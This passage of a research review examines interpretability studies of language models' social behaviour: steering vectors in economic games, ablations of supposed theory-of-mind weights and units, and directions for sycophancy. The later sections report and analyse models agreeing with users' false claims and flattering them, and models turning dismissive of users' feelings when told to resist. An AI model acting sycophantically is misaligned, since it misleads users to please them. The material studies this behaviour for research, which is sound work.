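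Ma added this vector at 31 layers and 61 strengths, both positive and negative, and ran 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. For each combination, he estimated how much more likely female characters were than male ones to transfer any money. The difference was significant in 320 cases. Female characters were more likely to transfer money in 315 of those, including cases where he had subtracted the vector. The correlation between the vector's strength and the size of the difference was below 0.05. Ma concludes that the manipulations can substantially alter the model's decisions, but acknowledges that they show no clear pattern.

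The results are close to what we would expect if the injections had done nothing. Before any injection, the coefficient for female characters was 0.211, positive but not significant. If its true value was 0.18 throughout, then with about 615 usable trials per run, sampling error alone would make about 17% of the runs significant, nearly all of them positive. This calculation is not in the article. Ma found that 16.9% of the runs were significant. The injections may have had no effect because the published formula adds the same vector whatever the character's gender, which would push male and female characters in the same direction and leave the difference between them largely unchanged.

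*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports a much clearer effect from a direction for altruism. As the researchers added the direction more strongly, the average donation rose from $15 out of $100 to as much as $55. Subtracting it slightly increased selfish choices at first, but stronger subtraction made the model offer more. Adding a direction can therefore increase giving even if subtracting it does not reliably reduce giving. At extreme strengths, whether the direction was added or subtracted, the model's stated reasoning sometimes contradicted its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

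*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), has the best controls of these studies. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the player generous or selfish. The model gave away 49.1% of its money on average as a generous player and 22.1% as a selfish one. To find what differed inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

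They then tested for mediation, as described at the start, by swapping feature values between the two conditions. Giving 328 features their "selfish" values under the generous prompt lowered donations by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the prompts. Swapping 328 features picked at random from the others that differed between the prompts lowered donations by 0.6 points. The chosen features had responded most strongly to tasks that need multi-step reasoning, so some may support deliberation in general.

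A steering vector built from these differences also changed behaviour in other games. In the Trust Game, an investor gives money to a partner, hoping to get some of it back. The average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues added the vector, and fell to 2.8% when they subtracted it. The vector hardly changed the answers to three non-social reasoning puzzles, so it is unlikely to be shifting the model's numbers in general. However, a puzzle with one correct answer may be harder to disturb than a free choice of how much to give.

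These features mediate part of the effect of the word "generous" or "selfish" in the prompt. That word describes the model's own character, so the experiment shows how an assigned role affects giving, but not how the model uses information about a partner.

### A direction tied to the word "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered Llama-3-8B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only on fixed prompts. They set the component of the model's activation along one direction to a chosen value c, where c = 0 would be a projection ablation. As they raised c from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose from 0% to 92.5% without ever falling, and the model's text stayed fluent.

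They then repeated the direction-finding procedure on three new sets of prompts. The three new directions were nearly identical to each other but almost perpendicular to the original. Fixing the component along the new direction at 30 raised the probability of cooperating to at most 51%. The original direction clearly affects the choice, but the procedure does not reliably find it. Lorè and colleagues could run the same check by rebuilding their direction from new games.

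Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also ablated attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens. Silencing the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by 4.1 percentage points. To confirm that their ablation worked, they silenced all 32 heads in one layer, which changed the probability by 22 points. They conclude that the five heads do not carry the tendency to cooperate. But the effect per head was about the same in both cases. Silencing just one of the five also changed the probability by up to 7.2 points, so their effects may partly cancel when all five are silenced.

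Much of the behaviour depended on the names of the actions. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and left the game otherwise the same, the cooperation rate of the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six other games with these neutral labels, Llama-3-8B's preference developed from layer to layer in one of two patterns, depending on which label the prompt listed first and not on the payoffs. In the cheap-talk games, A was always the cooperative action, and the prompt always listed it first.

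## Damaging theory-of-mind parameters and units in language models

In the repeated games, researchers had to infer from a model's moves whether it was using information about its partner. Asking the model what someone else believes is more direct. Theory of mind is the ability to track what others know, want and believe, including their false beliefs. Several groups have damaged small sets of weights or units that seemed to support this ability in language models, then measured how well the models still answered questions about beliefs.

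### A false-belief question

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, give this example. James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise. While he is out, his wife Linda moves them to a key cabinet. James comes home and wants his keys. The model must complete two sentences, one about where the keys will be taken from and one about where James will look for them.

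The first answer is the cabinet and the second is the drawer. To get the second, a model has to remember both locations, recognize that James was away when the keys moved, and name the last location he knew about. But a model that always named the first location in the story would also get the second answer right. True-belief controls expose this shortcut. In one control, James watches Linda move the keys, and in another she tells him afterwards, so in both cases he will look in the cabinet. In a third, Linda leaves the keys in the drawer.

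Another type of story uses a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside, so Sam should believe the bag contains chocolate. Controls include stories in which the label is correct or Sam opens the bag.

### Why the score is only a proxy

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, performed about as well as adults overall on questions like these. It did better than adults on sixth-order questions, which nest six mental states inside each other ("I think that you believe that she knows" nests three).

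It is less clear how the models arrive at their answers. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out alternative explanations such as associative learning, as researchers who study animals do. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes an experiment that used GPT-3's word probabilities in a false-belief story to measure how well language statistics alone predict the answer. If those statistics fully predicted people's answers too, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce those answers.

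Even a well-reasoned answer about James is not social behaviour in the sense used so far, because James exists only in the prompt and nothing the model writes affects him. A model that tracks his beliefs might still fail to notice that a user's information is out of date. Wu and colleagues measured only answers to questions, so a lower score after damage does not show that the model would treat a partner differently. The same limitation applies to the other theory-of-mind ablations.

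### Selecting and damaging the weights

Wu and colleagues looked for weights that strongly affect a model's error on theory-of-mind stories. They estimated each weight's sensitivity from its gradient g, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes:

F = (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n

Each g is the gradient from one story, and n is the number of stories. Squaring the gradients before averaging keeps them from cancelling across stories, as they otherwise largely would in a trained network. For example, a weight with gradients of +2 and −2 on two stories has an average gradient of zero but a sensitivity of 4.

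The researchers selected the most sensitive weights in each weight matrix, a tiny share of the total. Damaging all of these also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the researchers made a second list of weights that were sensitive on general web text and spared any weight on both lists. They set each weight left on the first list to the average of the unselected weights in its matrix.

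The researchers tried 25 shares of the weights, between 0.0002% and 0.005%, and reported the one that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score most. For Llama-3-8B, this was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of its 8 billion weights. Choosing the share this way exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some of the variation between shares is chance.

Fourteen of the models use rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing where each word stands in a text. Damaging their theory-of-mind parameters lowered their average score from 57.2% to 45.6%, as calculated from the published scores. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, falling from 66.9% to 43.4%, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly changed. Damaging the same share of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

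The random control shows that the method finds unusually important weights, but not that they are important for theory of mind in particular. A better control would damage weights that the same procedure selects for a non-social task, such as arithmetic.

### True-belief questions suffered too

The true-belief stories provide another comparison. The table shows averages of the 14 models' published scores, in percent. The paper does not report these averages.

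| Story | Question | Before damage | After damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading label | False belief | 48.5 | 41.6 |
| Misleading label | True-belief controls | 73.9 | 59.2 |
| Moved object | False belief | 33.2 | 22.8 |
| Moved object | True-belief controls | 51.5 | 40.8 |

The damage clearly extended beyond false-belief questions. The controls lost about twice as many points as the false-belief questions in the label stories, and about the same number in the moved-object stories. However, the false-belief scores had less room to fall, and in the moved-object stories they lost a larger share of their starting value (31%, compared with 21% for the controls).

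Some of the controls involve tracking what a character knows, so damage to theory of mind could lower those scores too. But a model with no concept of belief could answer by stating the facts when the keys never move or the label is correct, and scores on these two controls still fell by 8.4 and 11.1 points.

In some models, the false-belief score rose after the perturbation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 87.5% to 96% on the label stories, but its score when the character had opened the container fell from 41% to 17%. Both changes would occur if the model answered more often with the contents named on the label, so the perturbation may have strengthened its bias towards the label without changing its ability to track beliefs.

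### Damage to language and position

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary text, general knowledge and repetition. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, generally rose only a little, but in Llama-3-8B it rose 21%, from 6.14 to 7.46.

Most of the models did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers note that scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics and moral scenarios, which they regard as closer to theory of mind, and fell less or rose in high school mathematics and global facts. But scores also fell sharply in logical fallacies, a subject with no obvious connection to other people's beliefs. The damage could lower scores more on questions that require careful reading of a passage than on questions that test stored facts, whatever their subject.

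In the repetition test, the models had to copy passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the damaged models did significantly worse, especially on longer passages. The researchers call this ability contextual localisation, but their score only counts how many of the original tokens appear somewhere in the copy, so a copy with every word in the wrong order would get full marks. The lower scores therefore show that the damaged models omitted words, which could result from losing their place or from failing to follow the instruction.

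The damage was partly off-target because the same weights affect performance on belief questions, factual questions and copying. Without further comparisons, the lower false-belief score is not enough to conclude that these weights belong to a dedicated social mechanism.

### The link to positional encoding

The researchers' explanation is that the perturbation disrupts how the models use token positions. In a language model, attention computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The larger the dot product between a token's query and an earlier token's key, the more the later token draws on the earlier one.

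Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Tokens at positions 10 and 14 differ by four steps of rotation, as do tokens at positions 110 and 114, so the dot product depends on the distance between tokens. Some pairs rotate more slowly than others, and these may carry information more stably across long passages.

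Activations in the queries and keys were concentrated in a few of these pairs, and so were the sensitive weights. Damaging these weights also weakened attention to the first token in the text, where many attention heads place attention that isn't needed elsewhere. In Llama-3-8B, the average angle between the affected queries and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°, and the vectors became slightly shorter. Together, the average changes in angle and length imply a fall of about 19% in the dot product, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. At layer 10, more than 30% of these concentrations of attention shifted. In one example, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" attended to commas instead.

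Jamba, the only model tested without rotary encoding, behaved differently. No share of damaged weights lowered its theory-of-mind score, which rose slightly from 61.8% to 63.4%. Wu and colleagues infer that Jamba handles theory of mind by a different mechanism. But Jamba also combines ordinary attention with another type of layer, so this comparison alone can't show that the positional encoding caused the difference.

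The work later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. In a Stevens Institute of Technology release, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says the models "use built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words" to form internal "beliefs". The results are compatible with this account, but the same patterns would also help a model follow a recipe or a set of directions. The evidence fits damage to a general reading mechanism better than damage to a mechanism specific to reasoning about other minds.

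### Finding units with tests from neuroscience

Another approach is to choose units by their activity. Neuroscientists use functional localisers, pairs of tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest, to find brain areas that respond more to one task than to the other. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same tests to language models.

To find language units, the researchers gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words. They recorded the output of every block of layers, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to invented words. In all ten models, removing the top 0.125% of units significantly reduced scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. Models that had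 correctly continued "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish when the top 1% was removed.

The theory-of-mind contrast compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 "false-photograph" stories, in which a photograph, map or text describes a situation that has since changed. Both types involve an outdated record of the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a person who believes it. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied baseball game that then ends 5–3. In one false-photograph story, old novels describe a country as rich, but a plague has since ruined its economy.

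AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the 1% of units that responded most to the false-belief stories and tested the models on 620 short stories about moved objects. Removing these units reduced false-belief scores more than removing random units did in only four of the ten models. Mistral-7B-Instruct was among the four, while Phi-3.5-mini showed no difference. The published P value for the four is hard to interpret because it covers only models selected for showing the effect.

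With 20 stories, the localiser may have chosen the wrong units. Taking the top 1% of 131,072 units always yields about 1,310, even if the stories affect none of them differently. In that case, about the same number would pass a one-sided test at P < 0.01 by chance. The selected units were more scattered across layers than the language units, and the researchers suggest this may reflect the small number of stories.

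The language result shows how severe off-target damage can be. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't perform any task posed in words. It would also fail a false-belief test, but that failure wouldn't show that its language units represent beliefs.

### Larger models

The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters, and specialised units might emerge only in larger ones. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They chose units with the same 20 stories, then tested the language models on three sets of false-belief questions.

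Setting the top 1% of units to zero did not reduce scores significantly more than removing random units or the lowest-ranked 1%. The researchers describe the lowest-ranked units as the least involved in the task, but these units are a poor control. The ranking subtracts each unit's response to the photograph stories, so the units at the bottom are those that responded most strongly to photographs. They could be important for following an outdated record, which a false-belief question also requires. The comparison with random units does not have this problem.

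Jamaa and colleagues also used a localiser for demanding reasoning, which compares hard and easy arithmetic. Removing the units it identified reduced scores on all three sets of false-belief questions more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. We would expect nearly the opposite if the models had a dedicated theory-of-mind mechanism. The result suggests either that the models answer false-belief questions with general reasoning or that the theory-of-mind localiser doesn't find units that matter.

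### Better evidence for separate social neurons

A localiser, like a probe, can select units that respond to a story without affecting the answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains.

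Each question came in two versions with different correct answers. In one social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to predict how Ali feels. To estimate each neuron's contribution, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2.0 in one version and 0.5 in the other, and each unit of activation raises that preference by 0.4, its estimated contribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

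Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested their effect on every other task. They replaced these neurons' activations with values from the alternative version of the question, the swap described earlier as a test of mediation. Setting the activations to zero or to their averages gave similar results. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

| Domain of the chosen neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
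|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Ablating the social neurons affected other social tasks about four times as much as non-social ones. Neurons from the other domains showed the reverse pattern, which makes this a double dissociation and means that the social tasks being more fragile can't explain it. Shared vocabulary could explain part of it, because social questions mention people and feelings. But GPT-2, an older model that failed the reasoning tasks, showed no separation between social, physical and formal reasoning. Controlling directly for prompt similarity also left some of the overlap between neurons unexplained.

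This is the best evidence so far that language models handle social questions partly with separate neurons, but it is weaker for beliefs. The effect was smaller within the social domain than within the other three. Of the nine social tasks, three concern emotions, two concern norms and two concern relationships. Only two involve beliefs or goals, and the belief task asks what a person would conclude from evidence, a conclusion that needn't be false. Much of the average effect could come from neurons that help a model choose between "joyful" and "sad" without tracking anyone's false beliefs. Reporting how ablating the other social tasks' neurons affects the belief task alone would show how much it shares with them.

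The results therefore don't directly contradict those of Jamaa and colleagues, who tested false beliefs. Han and colleagues also studied neurons inside the layers, while Jamaa and colleagues studied the outputs of whole blocks. A useful next step would be to use Han and colleagues' method to choose neurons with false-belief stories, then test those neurons on photograph stories.

### Comparison tasks for the two readings

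If an ablation lowers a model's score on questions about where James will look, the following tasks would help show whether the ablation damaged belief tracking or something more general.

| Comparison task | What it shares with the belief question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Say where the keys are now | The story and both locations | Any outdated record |
| Say where the keys are in a photograph taken before Linda moved them | An outdated record that conflicts with reality | A person who believes it |
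| Say whether James left before or after Linda moved the keys | The order of events | Any inference about belief |
| Repeat the story word for word | Reading and keeping one's place | All reasoning |

If only the belief score falls, a dedicated mechanism becomes plausible. If the photograph score falls equally, the ablation has probably damaged the model's ability to keep an outdated fact separate from a current one. If all five scores fall, the model can no longer read the story properly. The stories of Wu and colleagues already include a sentence about where the keys really are, so scoring that sentence separately from the one about James would be an easy first check.

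The belief question may also be the hardest of the five, so the researcher would need to show a double dissociation by finding a second ablation that worsens performance on the photograph question but not on the belief question. Double dissociations can also separate related social behaviours from each other. Lesion studies in animals need them too, because damage to one brain area can disturb distant ones.

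Wu and colleagues could also use these tasks to select weights. They spared weights that were sensitive on general web text, but such text may contain few passages where the order of events matters as much as it does in the key story. Sparing weights that are sensitive on photograph stories would leave a set more specific to beliefs. If damaging that smaller set no longer lowered the false-belief score, the original drop probably came from damaging weights with a more general function.

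### Social reasoning may depend on general abilities

A defender of the theory-of-mind interpretation could object that these comparisons set the wrong standard. Predicting where James will look requires knowing whether he left before the keys moved. If positional encoding supplies the order of events, it is part of how the model reasons about James, and damaging it would disrupt theory of mind even though the model also uses it for recipes.

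Other research supports the idea that models build social reasoning from general parts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism in which a model marks characters and objects by their order in the story, then looks back to retrieve what a character knows. This would be useful in any story with several things to keep apart. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words.

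The objection is a good reason not to treat every shared component as irrelevant. But it changes the claim from "these weights serve theory of mind" to "theory of mind needs these weights, as do other abilities", which is also true of the weights that let a model read at all. It helps to distinguish abilities that the inference itself requires from those that only this form of the test requires. A person who can't read will fail a written false-belief test but may pass when actors perform the story, whereas a person who can't remember the order of events will fail both.

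Models that process images allow a similar comparison, because the story about James could be told in pictures, followed by a short question. If damaging the weights impaired only the written version, the earlier drop would mostly reflect impaired reading. If it impaired both versions while the model could still describe each picture correctly, the weights would be contributing something needed for the inference in either form. Jamaa and colleagues could have run this test on their five image models, but they used those models only on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

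## Separating sycophantic agreement, flattery and honest agreement

James and Linda exist only in the prompt, but a chat assistant also interacts with a real user. A language model is sycophantic when it defers to a user or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. This is social behaviour in the sense used earlier, because the answer depends on what the user believes or seems to want.

In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls the user brilliant and also answers 5. It could have flattered the user and still answered 6, or answered 5 without a compliment. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been correct.

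A single score can hide the differences between sycophantic agreement, flattery and honest agreement. Suppose a model agrees with 40 out of 50 false claims and all 50 true ones. One ablation reduces these numbers to 10 and 49, and another reduces them to 10 and 12. Both cut agreement with false claims from 80% to 20%, but the second also makes the model disagree with most true claims. These counts don't measure whether the model still flatters users.

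Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore measured three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement means repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise means giving the user exaggerated praise, whatever the answer. They kept only questions the model could reliably answer when the user made no claim. Otherwise, a model that deferred because it didn't know the answer would have counted as sycophantic. Some prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that praise for a simple subtraction was clearly excessive.

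### One direction for each behaviour

The researchers used one set of arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in. They recorded a model's activation at the end of each answer. As in the cheap-talk study, each direction was a difference between two averages, here the average activation with a behaviour minus the average without it.

This difference of means needs no training. It cancels out anything that varies equally in both groups, such as the topic, but keeps any consistent difference between them, so the choice of examples matters. For instance, the examples included remarks such as "You are not exceptional" so that the praise direction would not detect just any comment about the user.

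They then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. In the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier mistook 42% of sycophantic agreements for genuine ones in the early layers but only 7.5% in the late ones.

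The activations therefore come to distinguish two kinds of agreement that can look identical in the text. But perpendicular directions can still share a component. Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 1 when the model agrees and 0 when it disagrees. The second outputs 0.5 for agreement with a true claim, −0.5 for agreement with a false one and 0 for disagreement. If true and false claims are equally common and the model agrees with half of each, the difference of means gives:

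- sycophantic agreement: (1, −0.5) − (1/3, 1/6) = (2/3, −2/3)
- genuine agreement: (1, 0.5) − (1/3, −1/6) = (2/3, 2/3)

These directions are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the output of the general agreement unit. The similarity of 0.07 doesn't rule out such a unit in Qwen, so the behaviours themselves need testing.

### Strengthening and weakening the directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues added a multiple of each direction at one layer at a time and measured all three behaviours. The table shows the change in the target behaviour in percentage points, averaged across layers. The number in brackets is the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours at each layer, also averaged across layers.

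| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Every direction changed its target behaviour more than it changed any other behaviour. The evidence for separate mechanisms is weakest in Llama, where the praise direction changed one of the agreement behaviours by 7.9 points on average, which is more than the sycophantic-agreement direction changed its own target.

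The results for the two kinds of agreement are also less informative than they look, because a single direction for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Agreement could therefore only rise on the false claims and fall on the true ones, so the researchers added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one. Adding a general agreement direction could likewise raise agreement only with false claims, and subtracting it could lower agreement only with true ones.

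The test does count against another explanation, that the sycophantic direction simply makes the model give false answers. If the direction did that, agreement with true claims would have fallen as well.

The praise scores have a different weakness. The researchers had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and used a classifier to judge whether the adjective was positive. A direction that made the model more positive about everything would also raise these scores. Asking the model to describe a film or a stranger would show whether the direction affects only how it describes the user.

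### A table with room to move both ways

A harder test used 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. In one prompt, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests that it is a secret military base. Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its answers and with a true one in 6.2%, which left room for both rates to rise or fall. The table shows the change in percentage points after the researchers added or subtracted each direction at layer 46.

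| Direction | Change | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | Weakened | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement | Strengthened | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | Weakened | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement | Strengthened | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Sycophantic praise | Weakened | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Sycophantic praise | Strengthened | +0.2 | 0.0 |

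Each agreement direction mainly changed its own behaviour, which is a small double dissociation. This is much stronger evidence than a fall of 4.5 points in one score, because general damage to the model should have affected both columns, and a general agreement direction should have moved both the same way by similar amounts.

The effect looks more selective than it was because the starting rates were very different. Weakening the sycophantic direction removed 9% of the agreement with false claims (4.5 out of 49.8 points) and 3% of the agreement with true ones (0.2 out of 6.2). The first drop was more than twenty times the second in percentage points, but only about three times as large relative to the starting rates. The researchers also didn't check whether the model knew the answers to these questions, so it may have deferred in some cases because it didn't know.

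The praise rows are hard to interpret because the TruthfulQA answers contain no praise. The researchers took the praise direction from another dataset and did not report any change in praise on these questions. The direction may have left agreement unchanged because it had little effect on anything in this setting.

The prompts in the main datasets came from templates, so the directions could partly reflect the wording. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore also used free-form conversations in which a simulated user keeps pressing a false assumption over five turns. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement direction. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one, so the effect on that measure was barely selective.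 The researchers computed new directions from this benchmark's responses, so the test shows that the method works outside the templates, but not whether the original directions do.

### What removing a direction did

The same study includes a projection ablation, but it measures how well a probe can detect a behaviour, not whether the model stops doing it. For each behaviour, the researchers combined the directions from all their datasets into a subspace and removed it from the recorded activations. They then scored the activations along the original directions and calculated AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it.

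Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement lowered the AUROC for that behaviour to between about 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the direction used to compute the scores was part of the removed subspace. Honest agreement and flattery remained detectable in later layers, which is more informative. In early layers, removing either agreement subspace made the other kind of agreement harder to detect, as we would expect if those layers contain a shared agreement signal.

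The researchers also projected out the other two behaviours' subspaces before steering, and the target behaviour still changed selectively. This is further evidence that a direction is sufficient to change its behaviour without the others. It doesn't show that a model needs the direction to be sycophantic. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the sycophantic subspace while the model answers the TruthfulQA questions, then count how often it agrees with false and true claims. The template questions would be useless for this test because the model almost never agreed with their false claims even with the subspace intact.

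Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, came closer to testing necessity. They gave Gemma-2-9B three personas that agree with users for different reasons: warmth, a wish for approval, or fear of conflict. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the corresponding directions from a run with the persona had very little effect on the model's next-word probabilities. After correction for the effect of random directions, it was less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

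Jain and colleagues infer that the model carries the same information redundantly. However, zeroing a whole layer damages the model so severely that 6% of its effect could still be a large change in how often the model agrees. They also removed the directions only at the last token of a single layer, so later layers could copy the information back from earlier tokens, as in the cheap-talk games.

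### When one direction changes two behaviours

Sycophancy also includes giving way on matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared this with giving way on facts. In the conversations studied, the model first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral about an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of capitulation and tested each direction on both kinds.

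In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each changed both behaviours by a similar amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The table shows how many percentage points each rate moved in Llama as the researchers varied the steering strength.

| Direction | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 11 | 59 |

Baez and colleagues compare the numbers within each column. Each behaviour responded more to its own direction than to the other, and they conclude that Llama's representations of the two behaviours are more distinct than Gemma's. Comparing within each row shows that the opinion direction is selective, but the factual direction changed opinions almost as much as facts. The results therefore fall short of a double dissociation, which would need both directions to be selective.

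Separating the directions was still useful. When Baez and colleagues used one combined direction in Llama, the lowest rates they could reach without too many unclassifiable answers were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. Using a separate strength for each direction lowered these to 9% and 7%. Because Gemma and Llama differed, a table made for one model may not hold for another.

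### Different directions with the same effect

A direction can reduce sycophancy even if it was not derived from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced the preference for sycophantic answers 68% as much as a purpose-built direction did in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The role directions had low cosine similarity with the purpose-built one. According to the paper, this shows that they are geometrically separate, but not that they work through different mechanisms.

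Two perpendicular directions can both overlap with the axis a later layer uses to score agreement, so subtracting either would lower that score. A row in a direction-by-behaviour table therefore shows how a direction can affect the output, but many other directions might produce the same row, including some the model never uses when it is being sycophantic.

Some apparent directions may be accidents of a small sample. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for activity that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot with 52 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a difference-of-means direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.53 on questions not used to compute it. Larger samples gave at best 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in a small Llama model. The same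 procedure perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a strong signal where one existed.

The researchers may have failed to find a direction because of where they looked. They report that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that directions from the main stream of activations between layers steered models poorly, while directions in a small set of attention heads worked.

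Scoring methods can also understate sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching a reply for the correct answer missed many capitulations, because a model that says "it's not Mars, it's Venus" has still mentioned Mars. This lowered the measured rate by about 18 points in one model and 24 in the other. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), strong steering towards sycophancy made a model generally choose "Agree", even when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". Such questions made up a third of the test, so the steering lowered part of the sycophancy score while the model's free-form replies became more sycophantic.

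### Less sycophancy, more coldness

Sycophantic agreement and praise are also only part of what people mean by sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test, for example, excessive emotional validation or accepting the way a user frames a problem, which are harder to separate from ordinary kindness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating replies, found a link between how empathetic a model seems and how sycophantic it seems. One of the questionnaire's three components, excitement, was associated with a favourable view of the model, while another, obsequiousness, was not.

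An intervention against sycophancy could therefore make a model unkind without making it less accurate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found this trade-off in eight recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The study changed the models' instructions, not their activations. Each model talked to a simulated user for ten turns, and a separate language model judged whether the model gave way and whether it responded properly to what the user had shared.

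All eight models were less sycophantic when instructed to put accuracy first. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the share in which the model ignored, dismissed or distorted the user's feelings or circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. In GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while failures of this second kind rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. In Claude Fable 5.1, failures of the second kind rose from 1.8% to 12.8%.

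The trade-off was largely avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote another set of instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. Sycophantic failures in Gemini fell to 24.9%, and each model mishandled what the user had shared in at most 2 of 110 conversations. The researchers had adjusted these instructions by hand to suit their own scoring rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests.

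The same two scores would improve the steering experiments. A researcher could subtract the sycophantic-agreement direction during these conversations and measure both warmth and agreement with true and false claims. If warmth fell, subtracting the praise direction instead would help show why. If that reduced warmth by a similar amount without changing agreement, it would suggest that the sycophantic-agreement direction also represents friendliness towards the user. If only the sycophantic-agreement direction reduced warmth, the model might treat any sympathetic reply as a form of agreement.

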